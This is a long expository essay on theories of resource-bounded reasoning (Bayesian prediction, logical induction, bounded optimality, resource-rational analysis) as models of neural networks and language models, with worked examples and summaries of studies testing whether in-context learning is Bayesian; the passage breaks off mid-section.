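# Four Theories of Resource-Bounded Reasoning as Models of AI Systems

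## Limited reasoning, and what a model of it should predict

Bounded rationality is the study of how reasoners with limited time, memory and computing power form beliefs and make choices. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence, introduced the term in 1957 as shorthand for his proposal to replace the perfectly rational decision-maker of economic theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. Simon had people and firms in mind, but neural networks are limited reasoners too. Four theories describe how such a reasoner should or would behave, each relaxing the ideal of perfect rationality in a different way. Computational Bayesianism treats a network as a forecaster that weighs hypotheses by the evidence for them. Logical induction is a theory of how to assign and revise probabilities for mathematical claims that nobody has checked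 yet. Bounded optimality concerns the best program that a given machine can run. Resource-rational analysis weighs the quality of an answer against the time and computation used to reach it.

### Perfect rationality and its two assumptions

A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how good the agent considers an outcome. Expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, or the sum of pᵢ · u(xᵢ). A bet with even chances of losing €10 and winning €20 is worth €5 on average. A bet with the same stakes that loses two times in three is worth €0 on average, so an agent that values every euro equally prefers the first. The probabilities are the agent's own, so a perfectly rational agent can be badly wrong about the world.

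In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon applied the ideal to the sale of a house. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Suppose one offer comes on each of three days, each equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, and the house must be sold by the third day. The perfectly rational seller works backwards. Waiting for the third day is worth $15,000, the average offer. The seller should therefore refuse $12,000 on the second day, which makes the expected sale price at the start of that day $16,000. So on the first day even $15,000 is too little, and the seller should hold out for $18,000. This plan brings in $16,667 on average. Simon derived the general rule that the lowest price to accept today equals the expected sale price if the house does not sell today. He added that to apply this rule, the seller needs virtually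 complete information about the chances of every later offer.

That is a demand for information about the world. Two further assumptions concern the reasoner, and no machine meets either of them.

Logical omniscience is the assumption that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it believes. People fall short of it all the time. Schwarz's *Logical omniscience* gives the example of a customer who miscounts their change and complains that it is wrong. The customer can see every coin and is missing no fact about the world, but has added the coins up incorrectly.

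Arithmetic has the same structure. Anyone who has learned long multiplication has all the information needed to work out 4,817 × 6,293, and a logically omniscient reasoner immediately gives probability 1 to 30,313,381. A person who glances at the problem can tell that the answer is near 30 million and, since 7 × 3 is 21, that it ends in 1, but can only guess the middle digits until they do the calculation. This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about claims that logic or calculation settles but that the reasoner has not yet worked out.

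Standard probability theory cannot represent uncertainty about logical truths, because its axioms give every logical truth probability 1, and this is not simple to fix. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that an agent might know the true physics of its universe and the exact starting conditions and still be unsure of most of what follows from them. A Bayesian reasoner weighs each hypothesis by how well it predicted the evidence, which it cannot do if it cannot work out what the hypothesis predicts. Starting with rough probabilities for mathematical statements and updating on each new proof also has problems. No computable assignment of probabilities agrees with all the consequences of a rich enough mathematical theory, a result that goes back to Gödel, and Demski and Garrabrant argue that beliefs revised in this way swing back and forth without settling.

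Scale alone would make omniscience infeasible. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak considered someone with only 140 independent beliefs. Checking them for consistency by brute force means testing 2¹⁴⁰ combinations of true and false, or about 1.4 × 10⁴². This would take an ultra-fast supercomputer 20 billion years, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*. Other methods are much faster on many sets of beliefs, but no known method is fast on all of them.

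The other assumption is that computation is free. The statistician Leonard Savage raised this problem in 1967 with the example of a person betting on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, the person must compute the digit, even if computing it costs more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking. He suspected, but could not prove, that trying to do so would lead to paradox.

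*Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013), which dates from a 1987 workshop, describes a hypothetical program in an intensive-care unit. A patient is struggling to breathe, and the program must estimate the probability of a certain condition before it decides on a costly treatment. The estimate grows more precise the longer the program computes, but any answer loses value as the patient waits. Horvitz multiplied the value of the estimate by a discount for delay. The product rises, peaks and then falls, so past the peak, further computing yields a more precise answer that is worth less. If the patient's condition worsens and answers lose value faster, a cruder method that improves quickly at first becomes more useful than one that would have been better with more time. The curves are sketches, not data from a real ward, but they show that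 the best method depends on how quickly delay reduces an answer's value.

### From satisficing to the best program

Simon proposed satisficing, which means accepting a good enough option instead of seeking the optimum. A seller can settle on an acceptable price, say $15,000, and take the first offer that reaches it. In the three-day example this strategy brings in $16,333 on average, 2% less than the optimal plan, and requires no backward calculation. In chess, satisficing reduces the calculation much more. Simon estimated that sixteen moves from the middle of a game allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, but found in two trial positions that a search for a clearly winning line, rather than the best one, needed fewer than 100. The statistician I. J. Good kept the optimum but included deliberation in its definition. His type I rationality is the ordinary ideal, while type II rationality maximises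 expected utility after subtracting the disutility of deliberation. *Bounded Rationality* (Doyle, 1998) traces a line from Simon and Good to the AI research of the 1980s on programs that control their own reasoning. That research produced anytime algorithms, which improve an answer step by step and have one ready whenever time runs out.

Type II rationality leads to a regress, because working out how long to think also takes thinking. Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, describes how a decision problem P gives rise to a second problem, F(P), which is to solve P while accounting for the resources that deliberation uses. Solving F(P) in the same way gives rise to F(F(P)), and so on. Most researchers stop at F(P) and hope that it is good enough. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed optimising the whole decision-making program once,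 from the outside, instead of optimising each decision. That ends the regress for the agent, but as Das observes, it shifts the burden to the designer, who usually has no way to find the best program for a complicated task. For neural networks, the training procedure searches for the program, and how close it comes to the best one has to be measured.

### How people make and use a language model

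A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It computes these probabilities through many layers of arithmetic, using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random. During training, the network predicts each next token in an enormous quantity of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This reduces the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to that token. The log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. With natural logarithms, it is 0.69 when the network gives the right token a probability of one half, and 4.6 when it gives it one in a hundred.

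Developers then usually add reinforcement learning. The model writes whole answers. People, another model or an automatic check (such as running code against tests) score them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This changes the training target from predicting text to earning a high score, so a theory that fits a network after the earlier stage may not fit it after this one.

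A trained network can still improve at a task within a single conversation, even though its weights stop changing when training ends. If its input contains a few dates rewritten in an odd format, followed by a new date, it will usually rewrite the new date in the same format. This is called in-context learning.

In the usual design, every token passes through the same number of layers, however hard the question is, so an immediate answer gets only a short chain of calculation. A model can extend that chain by writing out its working, because each token it produces joins the input for the next and adds another pass through the network. Reasoning tokens are the tokens a model writes as working before its answer, and their number is the usual measure of how much computation it spends on a question. Many systems can also call tools, such as a calculator or a search engine, whose results return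 to the model as further input. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, taking actions and reading the results, sometimes for hours.

### Four objects, four frameworks

"How does the model reason?" is therefore at least four questions, as the earlier example of 4,817 × 6,293 shows. The first is about the training process, which determined over months how much multiplication the weights would encode. The second is about the trained network's immediate answer, which is a single fixed calculation from input to probabilities. The third is about written reasoning, in which the model sets out partial products and adds them up, and which can vary in length with the difficulty of the problem. The fourth is about how an agent with a calculator decides when to use it. Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others, since a network that cannot multiply two numbers in an immediate answer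 may do so perfectly when it writes out the steps.

The frameworks also disagree about what is scarce and about what a best reasoner is the best of.

| Framework | Limited resource | What the reasoner optimises | Candidates for the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational Bayesianism | Data, and the network's capacity to represent hypotheses and average over them | Expected log loss of its forecasts | All forecasting rules; in stricter versions, only those the network can compute |
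| Logical induction | Computing time, for the reasoner and for anyone betting against it | Strictly nothing: the theory guarantees that no efficient bettor gains without limit at bounded risk | The guarantee covers all efficient betting strategies |
| Bounded optimality | Speed and memory of one machine | Expected utility in a given environment | All programs that the machine can run |
| Resource-rational analysis | Computation, at a price per unit | Quality of the result less the cost of the computation | The available ways of thinking, including how long to think |

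Each framework fits some objects better than others. Logical induction describes a process that revises its probabilities without end. A trained network carries no revisions from one conversation to the next, so its incoherent answers on a given day are evidence against the theory only if someone has claimed that the theory describes trained networks. Bounded optimality fits a trained network more easily, with the architecture as the machine and the weights as the program. Resource-rational analysis needs a resource that can vary in amount, such as reasoning tokens.

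### Norms, predictions and what would count against them

Each framework began largely as an account of how one ought to reason, and such a norm does not by itself predict how anyone will reason. The axioms of arithmetic determine what 4,817 × 6,293 is, but they do not predict what a tired schoolchild will write down, although nobody could recognise the child's mistakes without them. Expected utility theory has served as both a norm and a description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that classical economists often used it to describe how people do choose. Philosophers still dispute whether a standard that no physical reasoner can meet binds anyone, given the principle that "ought" implies "can". That dispute hardly matters for prediction, which depends on whether some process has pushed the system towards the norm, and how far.

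Language models have such a process, since training lowers log loss directly. This is a reason to expect behaviour close to a norm for forecasting, at least on inputs like the training text. It is not a reason to infer that the network carries out the calculations the norm describes. The economist Milton Friedman defended models of people who behave "as if" they maximised utility, whatever went on in their heads, and a network may likewise forecast as a Bayesian would without internally averaging over hypotheses. Das remarks that an agent with many tasks and one budget might be the best possible overall but second-rate at each individual task. A poor score on multiplication therefore does not refute bounded optimality, which makes the theory harder to test.

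We should therefore ask three questions about a framework. The first is whether it predicts a number before the measurement. Nearly any theory of limited reasoning is compatible with "accuracy falls as the factors get longer", but an error rate for five-digit factors, stated in advance, can turn out to be wrong. The second is how many parameters the researchers fit, and to how many data points. The third is what result would count against the framework.

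The house sale shows how easily an answer to that last question can fail. If waiting costs the seller nothing, taking $15,000 on the first day departs from the optimal plan and matches what a satisficer with a $15,000 threshold would do. But waiting may have a cost, in worry or in mortgage payments, and at any cost above $750 a day, taking the $15,000 is optimal. A theorist who may choose the cost after seeing the sale can therefore always call the seller's choice optimal. Sales can distinguish the two theories only if somebody measures the cost separately, or fixes it from one sale and uses it to predict the next.

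## Trained networks as Bayesian predictors

Computational Bayesianism is the view that a trained network's outputs are, or approximate, the posterior predictive for the distribution that produced its training data. The posterior predictive is the average of every hypothesis's forecast, weighted by that hypothesis's probability given the data so far.

Suppose, for example, that half the coins in a bag land heads 80% of the time and the other half 20%. A coin drawn at random from the bag lands heads three times and then tails once. An 80% coin produces this sequence with probability 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.1024, and a 20% coin with probability 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.0064, a sixteenth as much. So the coin is an 80% coin with probability 16/17, and the next flip is heads with probability 16/17 × 0.8 + 1/17 × 0.2 = 13/17, or 0.765. If every bias (probability of heads) between 0 and 1 had been equally likely at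 the start, the same averaging would give (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 0.667. The raw frequency of heads is 0.75. The two Bayesian answers use the same flips and differ only because of the prior, which is the probability assigned to each bias before the first flip.

The phrase "computational Bayesianism" has no settled use, and people who call a network Bayesian can mean different things. They may mean that its outputs match those of Bayesian inference, so that a network trained on coins from the bag gives heads a probability of 0.765 after those four flips. They may mean that its mechanism is Bayesian, so that something inside the network represents the two kinds of coin and the odds between them. Or they may mean that Bayesian inference is the ideal for judging a forecaster, even one that falls far short of it. The philosopher Lopez-Wild addresses the ideal in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*,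 proposing that a reasoner's beliefs should form a probability function that a computer program could calculate given unlimited time and memory. A theory that predicts what networks will do requires only that the outputs match.

### Why log loss leads to the posterior predictive

Suppose the training data consist of millions of flip sequences, each from a new coin out of the bag. Take all the sequences that begin heads, heads, heads, tails. At that point the network has the same input in every one of them, so it must give the same probability of heads, q, in every one. If a fraction p of these sequences continue with heads, the average log loss at that point is

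−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), whose only solution is q = p. The best forecast is therefore the fraction of these sequences that continue with heads. Since 80% coins begin this way sixteen times as often as 20% coins, they make up 16/17 of the group, and p is 13/17, which is the posterior predictive probability of heads. Nobody has to give the network a prior or Bayes' rule, because the prior is the mix of coins in the training data, and Bayes' rule describes how that mix changes when we count only sequences with a given beginning.

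Any other forecast costs extra. The extra loss is p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)), the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two forecasts. With logarithms to base 2, which give the loss in bits, a network that answers 0.667 for coins from the bag pays 0.033 bits more than one that answers 0.765. One that answers 0.75 pays less than 0.001 bits more, so training pushes only weakly against that particular error. (Raw frequency is still a terrible general rule. After a single head it gives heads a probability of 1, and if tails comes next the loss is infinite.)

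The argument works for any number of tokens and any family of sources. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) states it as a theorem that holds for any network architecture, so it cannot be used to determine whether a particular architecture will reach the optimum. A network is guaranteed to reach it only with enough capacity, unlimited data and perfect optimisation. The argument also does not apply to inputs that never occur in training, because they do not contribute to the loss.

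### A Bayesian reference with nothing fitted

To find out how close real networks come to Bayesian prediction, researchers need sources whose posterior predictive they can calculate. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, built several such sources and trained transformers on them. Transformers, the design behind most language models, have layers that can combine information from any earlier token, an operation called attention. Every training sequence came from a source with freshly drawn parameters, so the networks could learn only the family of sources and the prior over their parameters, which all the sequences shared. Feder and Urbanke calculated their reference, "informed Bayes", from that family and prior, without fitting anything to the networks' behaviour.

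For their simplest source, a coin, they trained one network on coins from the bag described above and another on coins with every bias equally likely, then tested both on coins from the bag. Over 256 predictions, the first network's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The difference between the two corresponding Bayesian forecasters was 2.290 bits.

The other sources are Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. A chain with a vocabulary of 64 tokens has a 64 × 64 table of these probabilities, which is too large to estimate from a short sequence unless the rows share some structure. The shared structure is different for each source.

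| Source | What changes from sequence to sequence | Largest or typical gap between network and informed Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, known encoding: each of 64 tokens stands for a pair, and the two members follow separate chains | Two 8 × 8 tables | 0.124 bits with two layers; 0.044 and 0.049 in two runs with four |
| Pairs, hidden encoding: the same idea with 16 tokens | The tables, and which token stands for which pair | 0.096 and 0.105 bits after 1,024 tokens with two layers; 0.002 with eight and more training |
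| Uniform base: rows share only how uneven they are | All 64 rows | 0.087 bits with two layers; 0.037 and 0.041 with four |
| Shared base: every row is a reshaped version of one set of token frequencies | The frequencies and the rows | Below 0.007 bits over the first 64 tokens with eight layers and more training |
| Mixture of three 64-token families | The family as well as its parameters | About 0.02 bits after four tokens with two layers; 0.005 and 0.003 with four |

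The hidden encoding is the most interesting of these because the network has to discover which tokens belong together in each new sequence. Informed Bayes does this by summing over all 259,459,200 possible encodings. After 1,024 tokens, its excess loss over a forecaster that has the true parameters is 0.038 bits per token, compared with 0.124 for a Bayesian that ignores the pairs. The two-layer networks had excess losses of 0.143 and 0.134, so they gained nothing from the hidden structure. Eight-layer networks with four times as many training sequences had an excess loss of 0.040 in both runs. Networks this small can't go through 259 million encodings one by one, so they must use a shorter calculation that gives nearly the same result. Feder and Urbanke changed the network size, the amount of training and the training schedule together, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

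Changing the source after training and predicting how the network will go wrong is a more telling test than the learning curves, since training pushed the networks towards exactly those forecasts. Feder and Urbanke randomly relabelled the 64 tokens of a pair source, which destroyed the separate chains. Informed Bayes, still using the old family, can only fit a pair of separate chains, so its extra loss never falls below a certain floor, however long the sequence. For one setting they calculated that floor as 2.237 bits. After 1,024 tokens the extra loss was 2.309 bits for the network and 2.299 for informed Bayes, a gap of only 0.010 bits. Most of the network's difference from 2.237 therefore comes from the finite length of the sequence. The network had learned the same error as informed Bayes, and a crude forecaster that counted which token follows which would eventually beat both.

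They also replaced the tables partway through a sequence. The losses from the two chains add up, so two new tables should add twice as much loss as one, or 0.345 bits at the 1,024th token. The measured increase was 0.350 bits. Any forecaster that handles the two chains separately and in the same way would show this doubling, so the close match is a weaker test than it appears. The network's loss also followed that of informed Bayes through the jump at the change and the slow recovery afterwards, which is a more demanding test.

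Two more tests stayed within the training family. The first measured predictions after a token's first appearance, when the sequence contains no example of what follows it. Other rows can still help if they share a base, and at one setting networks trained on the shared-base source saved 0.793 bits over a uniform guess. On the uniform-base source, where other rows don't help, the saving was below 0.0005 bits. The last test measured the value of token order, which a network can use by copying whatever followed the same token earlier. Order was worth 0.263 bits to the network and 0.262 bits to informed Bayes at one setting, and nothing to either when all rows were identical.

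These numbers were fixed before the measurement, with no free parameters, and any of them could have been wrong. Few theories of neural networks have evidence of this kind. But the networks had at most 26 million parameters and the sources at most 64 tokens. Feder and Urbanke also note that agreement in loss does not establish that a network computes a posterior.

### Wind tunnels and the question of mechanism

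Agarwal and colleagues also set out to look inside the network. They call their tasks "Bayesian wind tunnels" because conditions are controlled and the right answer is known exactly. In one task, each sequence reveals a one-to-one code over 20 symbols, one pair at a time. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such codes, too many to memorise. The exact posterior predictive for a new symbol gives equal probability to every output not yet used. After 17 pairs, three outputs remain and each gets one third. The other main task uses a hidden Markov model, a system that moves at random among five hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. The network must update the probabilities of the states as each symbol arrives.

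The researchers compared the entropy of the network's forecast, which measures how spread out the forecast is, with the exact value. The average error was 0.003 bits on the codes and 0.000075 bits on the hidden states. Different forecasts can have the same entropy, so they also compared the full distributions, which agreed closely. The network had trained on sequences of 20 steps, and at 50 steps its error was still only 0.029 bits.

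Not all other designs reached the same target. A plain feedforward network with the same number of parameters, given the whole sequence as one flat input, had an error of 1.85 bits on the codes and about 0.4 on the hidden states. An LSTM, an older design that carries a fixed-size memory from step to step, did well on the codes (0.009 bits) but failed on the hidden states (0.411). Mamba, a newer design of that general type, did well on both. Its error on the hidden states was 0.024 bits, compared with 0.049 for the transformer in the same comparison. That transformer's error was some 650 times that of the other transformer, which was nearly the same size but tuned for the task. The error therefore also depends a good deal on the training set-up, and the very small errors are possible but not necessarily typical.

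Removing any single layer from the transformer raised its error on the codes more than tenfold, and one component in the first layer was indispensable. In deeper layers, attention narrowed to the possibilities that remained. This looks like elimination in stages, but it is less clear that it amounts to weighing hypotheses. A network can produce perfectly Bayesian outputs without doing so if the Bayesian answer has a shortcut. For the codes, spreading the probability evenly over unused outputs gives the exact Bayesian answer, and this requires a list of 20 symbols rather than 2.4 × 10¹⁸ codes. Similarly, for the coin with a uniform prior, adding one to each count gives the right forecast without any representation of biases.

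A single forecast may also not reveal a network's implied beliefs. Someone certain that a coin is fair and someone who has just drawn a coin from the bag both give heads a probability of 0.5 on the first flip. After one head, the first person still gives 0.5, while the second gives 0.68. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, recover the implied beliefs by having the network continue a sequence many times. The distribution of the fraction of heads across long continuations is the network's implied posterior over the coin's bias. They trained a network on coins with every bias equally likely and gave it 32 flips, five of one kind and 27 of the other. The distribution closely followed the exact posterior, and continuations from an empty prompt recovered the prior. This is a stricter test of behaviour than comparing average forecasts, but it does not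 identify the calculation that produces the behaviour.

### How far a network can fall short

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split the error of in-context learning into the Bayes gap, which is the distance between the network's answer and the best possible answer given the examples, and posterior variance, which is the uncertainty that would remain even for a perfect forecaster. They use squared error instead of log loss. With a uniform prior, the coin's bias has a posterior variance of 0.032 after three heads and a tail, and no forecaster can average a smaller squared error. A network that estimates the bias at 0.70 instead of 0.667 adds a Bayes gap of only 0.001.

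Training can shrink the gap. Wakayama and Suzuki prove an upper bound on it that falls as the training prompts become longer and more numerous, provided the network has enough features. Only more examples in the prompt can reduce the variance. Uncertainty about which type of task the prompt contains falls exponentially as examples are added. For a coin from the bag, each extra head multiplies the odds that it is an 80% coin by four, so five more heads than tails make the odds 1,024 to 1. If the inputs at test time differ from those in training, the bound on the gap grows in proportion to the difference. The proofs cover a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention, so they support the general picture more than any particular number for a real model.

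A network with a small average gap can still forecast badly on rare sequences. Li and Teng (2026) construct worst cases of this in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. Suppose an opening occurs once in a million training sequences, and after it the network guesses blindly between two symbols for 10,000 steps. Each blind guess adds at most one bit of expected loss, so the added loss averaged over all training sequences is at most 10,000/1,000,000, or 0.01 bits. The training loss barely changes, yet someone whose sequence begins that way gets 10,000 useless forecasts. Averaged over the training mix, the added error stays in proportion to the gap, but in a single environment it can grow in proportion to the gap divided by that environment's share of the training data. These worst cases do not show that trained networks actually fail this way.

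Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, found a failure when they tested whether a transformer can tell which class a function belongs to. In one test, the function was either an arbitrary code over 16 symbols or a rotation, which shifts every symbol by the same amount. After three pairs that fit a single shift, Bayes' rule gives the rotation class a probability of 99.5%. With ordinary number tokens, the network came within 0.12 bits of the exact answer. When the researchers gave the symbols new meanings in every sequence, with a key at the start, the error was 1.28 bits, and a network 112 times larger also failed. Renaming symbols makes no difference to a Bayesian who can read the key. When the network only had to tell whether a function undoes itself, which requires no arithmetic, it matched the exact answer to 0.01 bits even with changing symbols.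 The posterior predictive was equally well defined in every case, but training did not always find a way to compute it.

### Solomonoff induction as a model of networks

A much bolder proposal specifies a particular prior, the one used in Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. Solomonoff induction takes as its hypotheses all the programs that could have produced the data. It gives a program ℓ bits long a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight and short programs count most. To predict the next symbol, it adds up, for each possible symbol, the weights of all programs whose output begins with the data so far followed by that symbol, and then compares the totals.

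Bayesian mixtures are appealing because their total log loss can never exceed that of any member by more than log₂(1/w) bits, where w is the member's weight (Sterkenburg 2026, *Solomonoff Induction*). If a 20-bit program predicts a sequence well, the total log loss of Solomonoff's mixture is at most roughly 20 bits higher than the program's, however long the sequence runs.

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. For any computable forecaster, including every neural network, a program can build a sequence by always adding a symbol to which the forecaster gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is therefore computable, but the forecaster loses at least one bit on every symbol. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a similar argument in 1963 against the possibility of a universal method of induction. A network can therefore approximate Solomonoff induction only on some sequences.

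The log-loss argument suggests that networks could get closer to Solomonoff induction by training on data from random programs, because the posterior predictive is then a version of Solomonoff's mixture. Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, trained networks on such data, with limits on the programs, and concluded that networks can learn universal prediction strategies this way. Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, favour comparing transformers to Solomonoff induction but point out a weakness in those results. Transformers were often the best design on sequences no longer than those in training, but often the worst on longer ones. Young and Witbrock suspect the cause is how these transformers encoded positions, which left them untrained on positions beyond the training length.

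Language models train on human text instead. Wan and Mei (2025) argue in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* that these models still approximate Solomonoff induction. The log-loss argument does not support this, because it makes the posterior predictive for the training text the target of training, and people do not write by running random short programs. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) note in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that a later version of Wan and Mei's argument assumes that the prior it constructs is already close to Solomonoff's, which is much of what the argument needed to prove.

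Zenil and colleagues also tested the idea on 26 versions of language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. They listed 177,591 small programs that generate sequences made up of three different digits, weighted them by length, and added a standard statistical code that estimates digit frequencies without regard to simplicity. A mixture that gives this code a weight of 0.10 can fall at most log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits behind it. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the code on its worst sequence, the median model 36.5 and the worst model 128. Over 256 digits, three other models kept falling further behind, while the three nearest the bound levelled off at about 7 to 13 bits, as a mixture that gave the code a smaller weight would.

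This is good evidence against treating a language model as that particular mixture. It is weaker evidence against the general proposal, because a Solomonoff-like forecaster need not give the code a weight of 0.10. The measurements also exclude any probability that a model assigned to tokens other than the three digits, which was as much as 83% for one model. A model could also fail this test while predicting web text in a perfectly Bayesian way, since streams of random digits are rare there.

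### Web text and the missing prior

One objection is that all the successes come from artificial sources with a known prior. Nobody can write down the prior for web text, so nobody can calculate what a Bayesian trained on it would predict.

The log-loss argument does not require anyone to write down the prior. Whatever process produces web text, each continuation of a given beginning follows it in some fraction of cases, and the best forecast is that fraction. But this reply defends the theory only by removing most of its content. Any network's forecasts are the conditional probabilities of some distribution over texts, namely the one the network would generate if it ran freely, so every network is Bayesian under some prior. The house seller example has the same problem, because a theorist could always call the seller's choice optimal by setting the cost of waiting after seeing the choice.

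The data are also a problem, because Feder and Urbanke could draw new sequences without end, while most long passages on the web occur only once. A network that only memorised its training text would have the lowest possible loss on that text but be useless on anything new. The predictor that a language model approximates instead depends on how training generalises, which the log-loss argument does not determine. Feder and Urbanke expect the match with Bayes to fail where training data are not fresh draws from a stable class of sources, because then there is no informed Bayes to approximate.

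The predictions carry over to language models in general form. On text unlike anything in training, a language model's old assumptions should keep making its predictions worse however long the prompt, as happened to the networks with relabelled tokens. Feder and Urbanke also expect it to adapt slowly when the source changes partway through. This prediction seems less secure, because web pages are full of quotations and changes of author, and a Bayesian predictor trained on them would have learned to expect such shifts. Dalal and colleagues tried their tasks on leading language models and found roughly Bayesian behaviour, with errors about 55 times those of their purpose-trained network. They could see only part of each model's forecast, so they take the figure as evidence that the language models' errors are larger, but not of how much larger.

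Some tests of whether a language model predicts like a Bayesian don't require specifying a prior. If the order of the examples in a prompt carries no information, as with coin flips, a Bayesian's forecast may change with the next example, but the expected value of the new forecast must equal the current one. This martingale property holds for every prior that treats order as irrelevant, so a researcher can check it on a language model without knowing the distribution of web text.

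## Where language models depart from Bayesian updating

The martingale property follows from exchangeability, the assumption that a sequence of observations has the same probability in every order. In the earlier example of three heads and then a tail from the bag of 80% and 20% coins, moving the tail to the front only reorders the factors in each coin's probability of producing these flips, so the forecast for the next flip stays at 0.765. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) gives the converse, a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti. Anyone who treats an endless sequence as exchangeable forecasts as if taking a prior-weighted average over sources of independent observations.

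If order carries no information, shuffling the examples in a prompt should not change the forecast, so one test is to shuffle them and see whether it does. A second test uses the fact that the fifth and sixth flips must be equally likely to land heads, given the first four. After three heads and a tail, the forecast probability of heads on the fifth flip is 0.765. The forecast for the sixth rises to 0.791 if the fifth is heads and drops to 0.680 if it is tails. Weighted by the probabilities of those two outcomes, the forecasts for the sixth flip average 0.765. A researcher can therefore have a model write many continuations of the same data and check whether its average forecast drifts.

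The probability that a model implicitly gives to heads on the sixth flip is the average of its forecasts for that flip over the fifth flips it generates itself. If a model's average forecast drifts from 0.765 to 0.70, it is treating the sixth flip differently from the fifth. This is inconsistent with Bayesian updating that assumes the order of flips is irrelevant, but the model might still be updating in a Bayesian way under the assumption that order matters.

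### The 2024 test and its successors

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) motivates the second test with a drug trial. Halfway through a trial of 100 patients, a company uses a language model to simulate results for the other 50, then decides from the combined results whether to continue. If the model's forecasts drift, the drug's apparent effect depends on how many patients the model has already simulated, even though the simulated patients provide no new evidence.

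They ran three experiments on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some cases, GPT-4. They also ran a Bayesian forecaster through the same procedure and checked whether each model's drift fell within the forecaster's 95% interval.

- **Coin flips.** The models saw 50 flips of a coin that lands heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time. When they continued for 25 flips, most stayed within the interval, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 flips, failures were more frequent.
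- **Gaussian numbers.** The models saw 100 numbers drawn from a bell curve and continued for 50 more. All except GPT-3.5 clearly drifted, and GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian forecast at other settings.
- **Sentences about patients.** Each of 80 patients had a symptom or not, and a disease with probability 70% or 30% accordingly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed.

Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The long continuations are the weakest part of their evidence. If a model has a 1% chance of losing track of the sequence at each flip, it will do so in 22% of 25-flip continuations and 63% of 100-flip continuations, so almost any approximation to Bayes would fail eventually. Falck and colleagues made this argument too and relied mainly on short continuations, which makes the Gaussian failures stronger evidence. They also found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse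 on coins than the largest GPT-3, and suggested instruction tuning as the cause. That explanation fits the log-loss argument, which covers only training to predict text.

*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. Each model answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers kept in the prompt. In the paper's worked example, Llama's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Placing five separately sampled answers in the prompt removed most of the early drift. Kim and colleagues note that settling is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. A model that copies its own earlier answers would also settle, though not necessarily at its initial probabilities. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama's repeated answers pointed to the right option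 50% of the time, compared with 78% when it answered once.

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the shuffling test to newer models. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and four open models saw the same testimony from trials at London's Old Bailey in three rounds, with either the prosecution's best evidence first or the reverse. The models' verdicts responded sensibly to the strength of the evidence but were only partly independent of its order. Trial evidence is a less clean test than coin flips, since a judge might reasonably infer something from what a prosecutor chooses to present first.

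Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, found a different failure in models up to GPT-5.6, which often lost correct answers as they saw more examples. In each task, the model sees up to eight inputs and outputs of a hidden short program and must give the output for a new input. The examples contain no noise, so once every program that fits them gives the same answer, further examples cannot change a Bayesian's answer. The exact Bayesian reference lost one correct answer for every nine it gained, always within the first two examples, and always recovered it. Across 98 runs, the models lost one for every two they gained, and about a quarter of the tasks that a model had solved at some point ended with a wrong answer. Later training made this worse in both model families where Ozelim and Zenil could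 compare training stages. In Ministral 3 14B, the text-trained version lost 9 correct answers, the instruction-tuned version 39 and the reasoning version 54.

### What order effects cost

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models fail these tests but dispute how much the failures matter. Models are trained to minimize log loss, so the researchers ask how much the order effects increase it.

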